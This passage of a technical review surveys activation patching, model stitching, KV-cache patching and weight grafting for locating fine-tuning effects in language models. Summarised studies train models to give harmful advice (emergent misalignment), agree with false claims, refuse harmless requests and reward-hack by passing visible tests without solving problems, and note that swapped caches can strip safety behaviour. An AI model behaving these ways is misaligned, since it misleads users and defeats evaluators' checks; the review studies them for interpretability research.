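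Apertus improved similarly, but through a different mechanism. Its states at the statement's words never transferred more than 23% into the base model, while its states after the statement transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. This is consistent with a change in how later positions use the statement, as in the second row of the toy example.

At layer 16 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B, the states at the instruction and question, which come before the statement, transferred 90% of the difference into the base model, though the interval was wide (63% to 100%). The states after the statement transferred only 9% at that layer, but 100% from layer 20 onwards. A search limited to the statement and the words after it would have missed most of the difference at layer 16.

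### Transfer in one direction only

The short chats provide a one-way case. The stitching experiment on them replaced all positions at once, and the table gives d′ for each combination of lower and upper layers.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| First 8 fine-tuned | Base | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| First 16 fine-tuned | Base | −0.70 | +0.27 |
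| First 8 (Apertus) or 4 (OLMo 2) base | Fine-tuned | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.73 | +0.38 |

In Apertus, replacing the first eight fine-tuned layers with base layers removed 92% of the effect of fine-tuning, but putting the first eight fine-tuned layers into the base model produced only 16% of it. In OLMo 2, four base layers removed 62%, while eight fine-tuned layers produced none. The effect appeared once the first sixteen layers came from the fine-tuned model. In Apertus, the effect therefore seems to require the changes in both layers 1 to 8 and layers 9 to 16. Testing only a boundary at layer 8 would have shown one-way transfer, while testing only one at layer 16 would have shown that the fine-tuned lower layers produce nearly the whole effect.

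The result also depends on the texts. On the textbook summaries, the first eight fine-tuned layers of Apertus were enough to remove the base model's ability to separate the two classes.

Gemma 3 4B has a sharper asymmetry on negated statements. Patching the fine-tuned model's states at the statement's words into the base model closed at most 19% of the gap, at layer 11 of 34. The reverse patch at the same layer cut the fine-tuned model's d′ from 3.42 to 0.09. The fine-tuned model therefore depends on its states at these words, but they are not enough to repair the base model.

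This matches the third row of the toy example, in which fine-tuning changed both the text and the reading of it. It could also mean that base states disrupt the fine-tuned model. Laubrock found that the two versions of Gemma 3 arrange their states for the authorship texts less similarly than the two versions of OLMo 2 or Apertus do, which makes a mismatch more plausible. The Gemma 3 4B base model put only 19% of its probability on "True" and "False", so its d′ describes only a small part of its output. The control suggested earlier for Du and colleagues' patches, which is to copy base states from the opposite statement as well, would help separate the two explanations.

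The asymmetry disappears higher up. From layer 20, the states after the statement transferred nearly the whole improvement into the base model.

### Hybrids outside the range of both models

Several of the shares above exceed 100%, which means that a hybrid run moved past its donor. The clearest case comes from stitching Apertus after layer 8 on the textbook summaries:

```
first 8 layers    layers above      d'
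base              base            +0.43
fine-tuned        base            -0.50
base              fine-tuned      +0.59
fine-tuned        fine-tuned      -0.04
```

The hybrid with fine-tuned lower layers scored −0.50, well below both unpatched models, whose scores fall outside its 95% interval of −0.74 to −0.25. The hybrid with fine-tuned upper layers scored slightly above both unpatched models, though its interval includes the base model's score.

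One possible explanation is that fine-tuning made two changes that partly cancel. In these four scores, replacing the lower layers with fine-tuned ones always lowers d′, by 0.93 or 0.63, while replacing the upper layers always raises it, by 0.16 or 0.46. A hybrid that receives only the harmful change would then score below both models. A hybrid can also be better for a similar reason. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most hybrids of different vision models beat both of their controls, which suggests that the models had complementary strengths. Unlike Laubrock's hybrids, however, those had a trained connecting layer.

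The other possibility is that joining the two models disturbed the judgment. The hybrid that scored −0.50 put only 39% of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the fine-tuned one. The score also depended heavily on where the models were joined. When only the first layer came from the fine-tuned model, d′ was +0.73, again outside the range of the two original models. But the hybrids still predicted ordinary text well, so they were not broken in general.

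As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models on judging whether statements about diverse facts are true, a task on which fine-tuning had barely changed their scores. Apertus scored 1.37 before fine-tuning and 1.60 after, and OLMo 2 scored 1.78 before and 1.74 after.

| Task | Apertus hybrids reliably outside the range | OLMo 2 hybrids reliably outside the range | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
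| Diverse facts | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 0.08 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | 6 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 0.46 |

Stitching therefore does not disturb every judgment. But the control differs from the authorship task in that fine-tuning left it nearly unchanged and the models were far better at it. A small disturbance leaves most pairs in the right order when a model separates two classes well, but it can reorder many pairs near chance, where the scores of the two classes overlap. Laubrock therefore considers the control incomplete and says the right one would be a judgment near chance that fine-tuning left unchanged.

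The study may already contain such a judgment. When asked whether hotel reviews were genuine, OLMo 2 scored 0.16 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.20 after it, but the stitching experiments on reviews used only Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3. In the short chats, scores were also fairly close to chance, yet every hybrid scored within the range of its two parent models, so being near chance does not always produce the effect.

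Until someone runs the missing control, a share of 181% is best read as evidence that the site matters, not as a measure of how much it contributes. A chart that cuts shares off at 0% and 100% hides values outside that range, so it should appear with the raw scores.

### Why one layer is not enough

A patch at layer 16 replaces the text states after later positions have already attended to the recipient's own text for 16 layers. If the patch has no effect, the remaining layers do not need the donor's text states. The difference may still have come from the text in earlier layers, as it partly did in Apertus.

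Laubrock's experiments show how easily a coarse search can miss the layer where patching has the largest effect. The first patches on negated statements covered only layers 8 and 16. In OLMo 2, patching the statement states at layer 16 had a partial effect, raising the base model's result from 0.63 to 1.51 on 300 pairs. Only the later sweep over 12 layers found the peak at layer 12.

Even a patch at the right words and a sensible depth can fail, because later positions may read those words at several layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name, they froze the name's state and checked that the answer stayed correct. That layer averaged 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and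 8.0 in Qwen3 8B.

They then gave all higher layers this finished state but replaced the lower-layer states with those from another person's name. Llama failed to give the right answer on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases the finished state was not enough because the computation also used the name's lower-layer states. A single-layer patch between models could fail for the same reason, even if the recipient decoded the donor's encoding perfectly.

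An effect can also spread over several positions, each too weak to detect alone. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a case inside a single model. Layer 18 seemed to do nothing when the paper tested attention outputs at the end of the prompt, but it became one of the main contributors when the patch covered all 34 positions. Patching all positions together is therefore a useful check before ruling out a layer.

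A peak at one layer also needs careful interpretation. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts mainly in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B, partly because layer 8 of 16 stood out in a regression. The regression predicted the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. The coefficient for layer 8 was −0.18, so a larger distance went with a smaller effect, which is not what one would expect if the change at that layer caused the gain.

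The layers that carry the difference can also depend on the behaviour. Laubrock's stitching points to weights in the early layers for authorship, and to weights mainly in layers 9 to 16 for negated statements. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) measured how late in the network a model settles on its next token. In six model pairs, the instruction-tuned model settled later, and the late feed-forward blocks had the strongest effect on this delay in both directions. These results are compatible because one training process can change different behaviours at different depths.

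A researcher could test whether fine-tuning changed the text states or how later positions use them by patching the text states at every layer up to a given depth at once. In those layers, later positions would then use only the donor's text states, but process them with the recipient's weights. If the difference transferred, the text states would be responsible. If it did not, but a patch after the text worked, the change would more likely be in how later positions use those states. Laubrock proposes this experiment for the negated statements but did not run it.

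## Behaviour carried by the stored prompt and behaviour carried by the weights

After a patch at one layer, later positions can still get information about the same words from other layers. Copying the KV cache prevents this, because the cache covers every layer and is the only way information from the prompt reaches a new token in a standard transformer. Having one model fill the cache and the other generate the answer therefore separates reading the prompt from writing the answer.

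Fine-tuning can change how a model processes the prompt or how it generates the answer. For example, a model trained to answer every request in German may store something while reading the prompt that pushes later computation towards German. The base model should then answer in German from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model should answer in English from the base model's. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model's cache may be much the same as the base model's, and the new weights may favour German words at each step of the answer. The fine-tuned model should then answer in German and the base model in English, whichever cache is used.

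The weights are responsible in both cases, since they also produce the cache. The cases differ in whether the changed weights have their effect before the answer begins or while the model writes it.

### Twelve tasks and three extents of patching

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle ran this test in both directions on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three were already instruction-tuned, so "base model" here means the model before one more round of training. They trained a separate rank-32 LoRA adapter for each model on each of 12 tasks, for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

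| Group | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| Conventions | answer in German; write without capital letters; refuse harmless requests; reason step by step even when told to give only the final number |
| Dispositions | give harmful advice (three training sets, on medicine, finance and extreme sports); agree with users' false claims |
| Capabilities | turn shipping notes into JSON records in a house style; parse requests into labelled trees; transcribe Georgian words into phonetic symbols; do the same for Hungarian |

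The three advice sets produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow field also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The test questions therefore came from outside the training fields.

The patches had three extents:

| Extent | What the donor supplies | What the recipient still does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without its last token | keys and values of all earlier prompt tokens | processes the last prompt token and writes the answer |
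| Whole prompt | keys and values of every prompt token | chooses the first answer token and writes the rest |
| Prompt and answer | keys and values of every earlier token, including the answer so far | computes and chooses each new token |

Even with the widest patch, the recipient generates every token with its own weights. The patch only replaces the stored activations for each token with the donor's, after the recipient has generated that token.

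Qwen3.5 is unusual because 24 of its 32 attention layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead of storing keys and values for each token. For those layers, Loos and Eberle copied that state. The trends matched those of the other two models.

Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and the recipient answered each one 20 times, so every reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers. Programs scored the conventions and capabilities, and a language model judged the dispositions.

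### Conventions and dispositions transfer, capabilities mostly do not

When the base models used the fine-tuned model's cache, they adopted most of the conventions. The weakest was writing without capitals on Qwen2.5, which levelled off at about 48%. The dispositions also largely transferred, but generally only when the patch included the last prompt token or the answer. Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% for its base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, it reached 4.8%, two thirds of the difference. The capabilities did not transfer, except for the two transcription tasks, which transferred partially.

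In the other direction, the fine-tuned models mostly lost their conventions and dispositions when they generated from the base model's cache. They kept most of their capabilities as long as the patch covered only the prompt.

Loos and Eberle sort the results by whether the fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model, and whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache to show that behaviour.

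| | Relied upon | Not relied upon |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | **a.** German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | **b.** step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Insufficient | **c.** misalignment on Qwen, when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | **d.** JSON records, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

In cell a, the behaviour follows the cache in both directions. The base model can already write German or refuse a request, and the stored prompt is enough to make it do so.

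In cell d, the behaviour depends on which model generates the output. The JSON model writes correct records even when it uses the base model's cache of the prompt, and the base model does not write them when it uses the JSON model's cache.

Cells b and c show one-way transfer, with a negative interaction in b and a positive one in c. Llama's step-by-step reasoning is in b because either the cache or the weights can produce it. It is a weak example because the base model already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate despite the instruction.

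The entry in cell c depends on a single token. When the patch stops just before the end of the prompt, the base model does not become misaligned when it runs on the fine-tuned model's cache, but the fine-tuned model loses its misalignment when it runs on the base model's cache. Extending the patch by one token moves the behaviour to cell a. The one-way result with the shorter patch therefore means that both stages matter when the boundary falls there. Laubrock's stitching of Apertus similarly gave one-way transfer with a boundary at layer 8.

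The table also reduces each rate to a yes or no, so lowercase on Qwen2.5 is in cell a with German even though it moved only partway in either direction.

Much of the split may arise because the base model can already follow any of the conventions when asked, while the house style for JSON records and the parsing task's 117 intents and 77 slot labels appear only in the training data. For these to transfer, the cache would have to supply vocabulary and rules the base model never learned. Loos and Eberle point out that other researchers have trained caches specifically to give a frozen model reasoning skills. The failure therefore concerns what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache, rather than what a cache can hold.

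When the fine-tuned parsing models generated from the base model's cache for both prompt and answer, 41% of answers on Qwen3.5, 34% on Llama and 17% on Qwen2.5 fell into loops of repeated slot labels or closing brackets. The base model's cache of a half-finished tree may lack the information the fine-tuned model needs to track how much of the tree is complete. The lower accuracy in this condition is therefore partly due to the loops, and is poor evidence that the skill lies in the cache. Loops were rare in the other tasks.

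### The tokens that matter most

To find which parts of the prompt were responsible, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time from the start of the sequence. They gave the recipient an answer written by the donor and compared its next-token probabilities with those of both unpatched models:

```
proximity(k) = D_base(k) / ( D_base(k) + D_tuned(k) )
```

Here *k* is the number of patched tokens, and each D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A value of 0 means the recipient predicts exactly like the base model, and a value of 1 means it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned model.

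On Qwen2.5, the proximity for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two of the misalignment sets rose early, at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around each message). The tokens of the user's request mostly added little. The markers between the request and the answer added a further shift, moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions.

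In Qwen3.5, which has no system prompt, using the fine-tuned model's cache up to the end of the user's text gave a proximity of only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions. Nearly all the rest of the shift came from the nine template tokens before the answer.

These tokens were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes a behaviour into positions that are always in the input, where it is available to every later token. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who combined a chat model's states at the template tokens with base-model states everywhere else and recovered much of the chat model's output distribution. The agreement on positions does not prove that the two results share a mechanism.

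Because the patch grows from left to right, if two tokens carry the same signal, the curves show the whole effect at the earlier one. The proximity is a ratio, so it is 0.5 whenever the recipient is equally distant from both models, whether that distance is small or large. A disruptive patch can therefore look like half a transfer.

### The same behaviour in different cells

Training at a higher learning rate changes the answer to where a behaviour lies. These are the shares of German answers on Qwen2.5 when the patch covers the prompt without its last token:

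| Training | Learning rate | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 78–97% | about 0% |
| LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 78–97% | 86% |
| All weights | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72% | 92% |
| All weights | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 21% | 97% |

The range of 78% to 97% covers all the LoRA learning rates in this comparison. German starts in cell a, moves to b as the fine-tuned model stops depending on its own cache, and ends close to d, where the cache carries little of the behaviour. The model and training data are the same throughout.

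Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve as LoRA at a learning rate 7.7 times higher, a factor that Loos and Eberle fitted to these runs. Training only the matrices that LoRA adapts, without the low-rank restriction, gave the same curve as training all the weights, so the shift comes from the freer form of the update and not from the additional weights. At the default learning rate, LoRA rank made little difference to the fine-tuned model's reliance on its cache, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ the share of German over the base cache was 10–17% at ranks up to 8 and rose to 65% at rank 512.

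After full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models showed emergent misalignment in 5% to 8% of answers. When the prompt's cache was patched, the rate was at most 1% in the base models with the fine-tuned cache and at most 2% in the fine-tuned models with the base cache. This is cell c in the table, where the behaviour requires both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights. The claim that misalignment is "in the cache" holds for lightly trained LoRA adapters but, on this evidence, not for full fine-tuning. The results for capabilities changed least. Even after LoRA training at 10⁻⁴, the base model produced no correct parses or JSON records with the fine-tuned cache.

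### Patches from the base model only

In several studies, researchers copied states from a base model into its fine-tuned version but did not try the reverse. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026, summarised by Loos and Eberle), Zhao, Wu and colleagues took models with emergent misalignment and replaced their cache for every position before the user's request with the base model's. The models became aligned again, and the same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones.

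The researchers also reduced the unwanted spread of the trained behaviour by adding a training penalty that kept the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's. Loos and Eberle also summarise Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), who copied base-model states at the prompt positions into a model whose misalignment had returned despite a defence during training. This reduced misalignment, especially when they patched earlier layers.

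Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, patched single layers to study why some behaviours spread beyond the system prompt used in training while others stay confined to it. They propose that a default persona, the assistant a model plays when given no instructions, influences its behaviour under every other persona. If so, training under a system prompt that evokes a persona close to the default would change behaviour under every persona.

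To test this, they trained 120 LoRA models, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts on each of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, they measured how far the average internal state under each prompt was from the state under the default prompt. Larger distances went with narrower spread (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

Zhao and colleagues ran the patching experiments on two of the behaviours, mentioning goblins in every answer and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They did not run them on emergent misalignment. They replaced the fine-tuned model's states with the base model's one layer at a time, either at the system prompt and the user marker or at the markers that open the assistant's turn.

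Behaviours that appeared only under their training prompt depended more on the system-prompt positions, while behaviours that spread to other prompts depended more on the assistant markers. In a Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the assistant markers at layer 16 lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Patches in early or late layers did not change the rate.

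General disruption is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the positions that matter differ consistently between models. But the answer tokens still attend to the markers' keys and values in the layers below the patch, which the fine-tuned model computed, so the remaining 46% does not measure what the model can do without the markers. A KV-cache patch replaces these keys and values as well.

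All of these experiments test only reliance. A behaviour that disappears when base states are patched into the fine-tuned model could belong in cell a or c, and one that survives could belong in b or d. The result at layer 16 therefore shows that the fine-tuned model uses its marker states for reward hacking. It doesn't show whether those states would make the base model cheat, as one would expect if they carried the behaviour by themselves. Patching only into the base model would test that, but it could not separate a from b or c from d.

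Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to a model's answers under the default prompt during reinforcement learning, and reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. This supports their claim that default behaviour matters for the spread, but because the penalty acts on outputs, this result, too, provides little evidence about which tokens carry the effect.

The one-way studies matter in practice because some systems reuse one model's cache in another to save computing time. According to Loos and Eberle, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their base models, and most of the models tested became more harmful. Replacing the values had a larger effect than replacing the keys. A base model's cache can therefore remove intended safety behaviour as readily as misalignment.

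### Why a state patch can fail when a weight swap succeeds

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) object in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that a patch both imports and erases information, because it replaces the entire state at its position. A patch at the last token in an early layer may overwrite what the recipient needs to select information from earlier words. In a late layer, it may erase information that attention has already brought to that position. Nief, Reber and colleagues propose swapping the weights that perform a computation and leaving the recipient's state in place.

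In an invented example of the difference, a base model and its fine-tuned version complete "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and only the fine-tuned model has learned the co-star. At the last token, the state contains two numbers, one for the fact and one for a cue that a name should come next. A feed-forward block looks up the fact. The base model's later layers multiply the two numbers to get the score for the right name. The fine-tuned model stopped computing the cue during training, and its later layers use the fact alone.

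| | Fact | Cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Base model with the fine-tuned state | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model with the base state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model with the fine-tuned look-up weights | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The state patch transfers none of the new behaviour into the base model and removes all of it from the fine-tuned one, because the patch deletes the cue. The weight swap shows that the base model's later layers can use the new fact perfectly well, so the failed patch is not evidence that the fact works only with the fine-tuned model's later layers.

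Copying only the look-up block's output would also have worked here, since this adds the fact without changing the cue. But a saved output was computed from the input to the donor's block, while swapped weights compute a new output from the recipient's own input, which may differ.

A state patch and a weight swap are the same operation when a researcher exchanges whole upper layers at all positions, as in model stitching, but they differ when the researcher exchanges smaller pieces.

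### Dynamic weight grafting on newly learned facts

The method processes the prompt one token at a time and can use a different mixture of weights for each token. In pseudocode:

```
cache = empty
for each position t in the prompt:
    weights = pretrained weights
    for each component c selected at position t:
        weights[c] = fine-tuned weights[c]
    output, cache = run(weights, token t, cache)
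return output at the last position
```

A token processed with the fine-tuned weights still attends to keys and values that the pretrained weights computed at earlier tokens. In a state patch, by contrast, the copied state comes from a run in which the donor model also processed all the earlier tokens.

Nief and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B on invented facts about films. They generated 1,000 sets of facts and wrote each set into about ten templates, half of them short articles and the rest single sentences or question-answer pairs. Different versions of the data used real actors, invented actors, or shuffled casts from real films. The researchers tested the models on completing sentences such as the one about Brad Pitt, and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

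| Fine-tuned weights used at | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | nearly that of the fine-tuned model |
| All positions except these | near zero |
| First actor's name only | partial in some cases |
| Last token only | partial, and much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| All positions except the last token | near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

The researchers infer two routes to the answer. The model can add the co-star to its representation of the actor as soon as it reads the actor's name ("enrichment"), or it can look up the co-star just before answering ("recall"). Either route can be enough for some models and sentences, but the complete result usually takes both.

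The last two rows match a KV-cache patch that leaves out the last prompt token, except for the choice of output layer. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the last token, the pretrained model answers from the fine-tuned model's cache, which isn't enough for Gemma, Llama or Pythia to find the name. With fine-tuned weights only at the last token, the fine-tuned model answers from the pretrained model's cache, and Gemma and Llama can often still find the name. New facts in these two models therefore behave more like Loos and Eberle's capabilities than their conventions, which makes sense because the base model has no co-star to retrieve.

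Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure, however. Nief and colleagues print five randomly chosen results for Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the last token only. Four count as correct, but the right name is the most likely token in only one. In another, "Uta" counts as correct with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" has 90%. The single routes also looked weaker when the researchers required the right name to rank higher.

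Their training was also fairly heavy, with ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. At a tenth of that rate, with ordinary text mixed in and no weight decay, the overall pattern remained but each route was weaker on its own. Loos and Eberle's German models likewise depended less on any one stage as the learning rate rose, so heavy training may create some of the redundancy that both methods detect.

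Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find the components behind the recall route. Under this curse, a model that learns "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" does not also learn the reverse. They trained one model on facts in a single direction, so that it knew the form of the task but not the tested facts, and a second model on both directions. They then copied weights from the second model into the first, at the last token only.

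In Gemma and Llama, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward blocks recovered nearly as much as the full attention and feed-forward weights. Leaving out the output matrix lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The queries, keys and values mattered little once both models could do the task. When the starting point was the pretrained model, the route also needed attention weights trained on the form of the task, at both the actor's name and the last token.

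The same positions mattered when Gemma learned from 20 Wikipedia articles, each with five rephrasings, about films released after the model was. Each route alone was weaker with these articles than with the invented data.

Weight swaps also produce hybrid models that can malfunction. These grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on words such as "the", perhaps because a mixture of old and new features makes no name clearly more likely than the others. A failed swap is therefore ambiguous in some of the same ways as a failed patch.

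### Where a change originates and where it takes effect

Suppose fine-tuning changes a neuron in layer 3, and its signal reaches the last token through an attention head in layer 15 whose weights did not change. Patching the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model transfers the behaviour, because that output carries the effect of the changed neuron. Copying the head's weights into the base model does nothing, because both models have the same ones.

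Sun and colleagues built Weight Patching to tell these apart. They first extract a direction for an instruction, such as writing entirely in capitals. It is the average difference between the instruction-tuned model's states on prompts with and without that instruction. The state of a model at a chosen layer then gets a score for its similarity to this direction. For each component *c*, two interventions on the same prompt can raise the base model's score:

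```
weight effect(c) = [ sim(base with tuned weights of c) - sim(base) ] / [ sim(tuned) - sim(base) ]
state effect(c)  = [ sim(base with tuned output of c)  - sim(base) ] / [ sim(tuned) - sim(base) ]
```

Swapping a neuron replaces its two sets of incoming weights and its outgoing weights. Swapping an attention head replaces its query and output weights. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B with their instruction-tuned versions, and six instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied.

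The two rankings overlapped little. In the capitals task on the 3B model, state patching picked out middle-layer attention heads, while weight patching picked out mostly early-layer neurons. Disabling a few of the top heads from state patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons from weight patching recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate origins of the instruction signal, that the heads collect and route it, and that later neurons turn it into the required output.

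They checked this by tracing which neurons supply the top 20 heads. On the 3B model, the traced neurons overlapped by 35% with those from weight patching, averaged over those heads and all six tasks. For the best-matching head, the overlap averaged 54%. These figures fit the proposed chain from neurons to heads, but many of the neurons that supply each head were not among those from weight patching.

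When the researchers moved only the top 5% of components into the base models, the components selected by weight patching consistently restored more instruction following than those selected by state patching. This would be expected if the state-based ranking includes many relays whose own weights changed little.

Measuring every neuron's effect exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3B model, so Sun and colleagues approximate it from gradients, which takes about six seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlap by 80% on the 3B model but by only 49% on the 13B model, so the approximation is better suited to choosing candidate neurons than to determining how important they are.

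Sun and colleagues score one component at a time, which also limits what "origin" means here. They found early neurons that worked collectively. Disabling a fairly small set caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Swapping only one such neuron can underrate it because the neurons it works with still have their base weights.

Weight Patching also leaves out the key and value weights of attention heads, because several heads often share them. These weights write the KV cache, so if fine-tuning changed how a head stores information about the prompt, the method would not attribute the change to that head. This omission may partly explain the preference for neurons over heads.

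## When the recipient cannot read the donor's state

In the film example, the base model could use the new fact, and the state patch failed because it erased a cue. A patch can also fail without erasing anything. The recipient's later layers respond to certain directions in the residual stream, and fine-tuning may have moved the encoding of a fact away from those directions. A probe trained on the donor's states would then find the fact, but patching the donor's state into the recipient hardly changes the recipient's output.

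### Sources of mismatch

Fine-tuning may have changed the length of the states. Attention and feed-forward blocks normalise their input, so doubling the length of a residual-stream state does not change the input to the next block. But the block's output does not grow with the state, so it makes up a smaller share of the sum passed to later layers. Suppose a state has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. After the sum is normalised to length 1, the added part has length 5/√125, or 0.45. If the patched state has length 20, the added part has length 5/√425, or 0.24. The recipient's layer computes the same output in both cases, but its contribution to the input of later layers is only about half as large with the longer state.

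Fine-tuning may also have shifted the encoding, adding the same vector to every state at a site, or rotated it, turning all directions together. In other cases, it may have changed several components at once, so that a head writes a new signal that only a retrained later block can use. This happened in the three-layer example, where fine-tuning changed both the text value and how the model reads it.

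A patch can also combine parts that never occur together in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this geometrically. Suppose all of a model's normal states for one class lie inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from a state at (1, 0) and the second from a state at (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Enough patches of this kind will leave almost any region of normal states. The paper also measures such departures in language models under three common types of intervention.

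A patched activation outside the normal region is harmless if later layers are insensitive to the direction in which it departs, but it matters if they respond in a way they never do on ordinary text. Patching one token position between models routinely creates unusual combinations of activations, because that position comes from the donor and all the others come from the recipient.

### A rotation of ten degrees

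A small rotation can remove most of a patch's effect. In this invented example, a state has two coordinates. The first is large and the same for every prompt. The second encodes a fact, and the base model's score equals this coordinate. Fine-tuning rotates both the states and the readout clockwise by ten degrees, so the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as before.

```
                             first   second
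base state, fact absent      10.00     0.00
base state, fact present     10.00     2.00
tuned state, fact absent      9.85    -1.74
tuned state, fact present    10.20     0.23

base score   = second
tuned score  = 0.17 · first + 0.98 · second
```

Each model scores 0 without the fact and 2 with it, but they score each other's states very differently:

| State | Score in the base model | Score in the fine-tuned model |
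|---|---|---|
| Base, fact absent | 0 | 1.74 |
| Base, fact present | 2 | 3.71 |
| Fine-tuned, fact absent | −1.74 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, fact present | 0.23 | 2 |

A crossed-input patch puts a state with the fact into a run without it. In the base model, the base state raises the score from 0 to 2, while the fine-tuned state raises it only to 0.23, 12% of that effect, even though the two states have a cosine similarity of 0.985. In the fine-tuned model, the base state raises the score to 3.71, nearly twice as far as the model's own state does. A researcher would report one-way transfer between two models that encode the same fact and give the same answers. If the rotation had been anticlockwise, the patch would have failed in the other direction.

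The change in the fact's own direction reduces the fact's signal by only 1.5%. The rest of the loss comes from the large shared coordinate, because the rotation turns part of it (−1.74) into the direction that the base model reads. Subtracting a control patch from a fine-tuned state without the fact removes this part and leaves a difference of 1.97 in the base model, almost the full 2. The same control would help interpret Du and colleagues' failed patches.

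### Damage that looks like joint dependence

General damage to the hybrid runs can produce the same arithmetic as a state and a later computation that need each other. Suppose joining the two models costs each hybrid run *d* logits, whatever the state contains:

```
S' = [ Y(F,B) - d ] - Y(B,B)  =  S - d
N' = Y(F,F) - [ Y(B,F) - d ]  =  N + d

N' - S' = (N - S) + 2d
```

The unpatched models lose nothing, so the damage lowers the apparent gain in one direction and raises the apparent loss in the other. In the following example, the true effects simply add:

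| Damage per hybrid | Y(B,B) | Y(F,B) | Y(B,F) | Y(F,F) | S | N | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the patch transfers none of the behaviour into the base model and removes all of it from the fine-tuned one. These four scores could result from damage or from a behaviour that requires both the fine-tuned state and the fine-tuned later layers. If the two hybrids lose different amounts, the interaction grows by the sum of the losses. Damage alone would explain Zhou's average interaction of 1.68 logits if each hybrid lost 0.84 logits.

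The derivation assumes that damage lowers the score, which is usually true of accuracy. A logit margin can behave differently, because damage may move it towards zero, which raises a negative margin. If the hybrids score −1 and +1 and damage halves both margins, their sum stays at zero and the interaction does not change.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, within a single model, the interaction between a patched component and the rest of the network scales with the distance between the original and patched activations. The interaction is negligible where the model responds almost linearly between those two activations. If one pair of models shows a larger interaction than another, this may therefore be partly because the donor's and recipient's activations are further apart.

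A task that fine-tuning left unchanged, as in Laubrock's control, can give a rough estimate of the damage from joining two models.

### Month arithmetic and line breaks

A failed patch may also have copied the wrong part of the state. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" and found that copying certain planes hardly helped the base model. Earlier research had found that the model represents numbers as positions on circles with periods including 2, 5, 10 and 20. One LoRA was trained on correct answers, while a second was trained without answers, only to make the circles for the starting month and the number of months more regular at the last token in layer 18.

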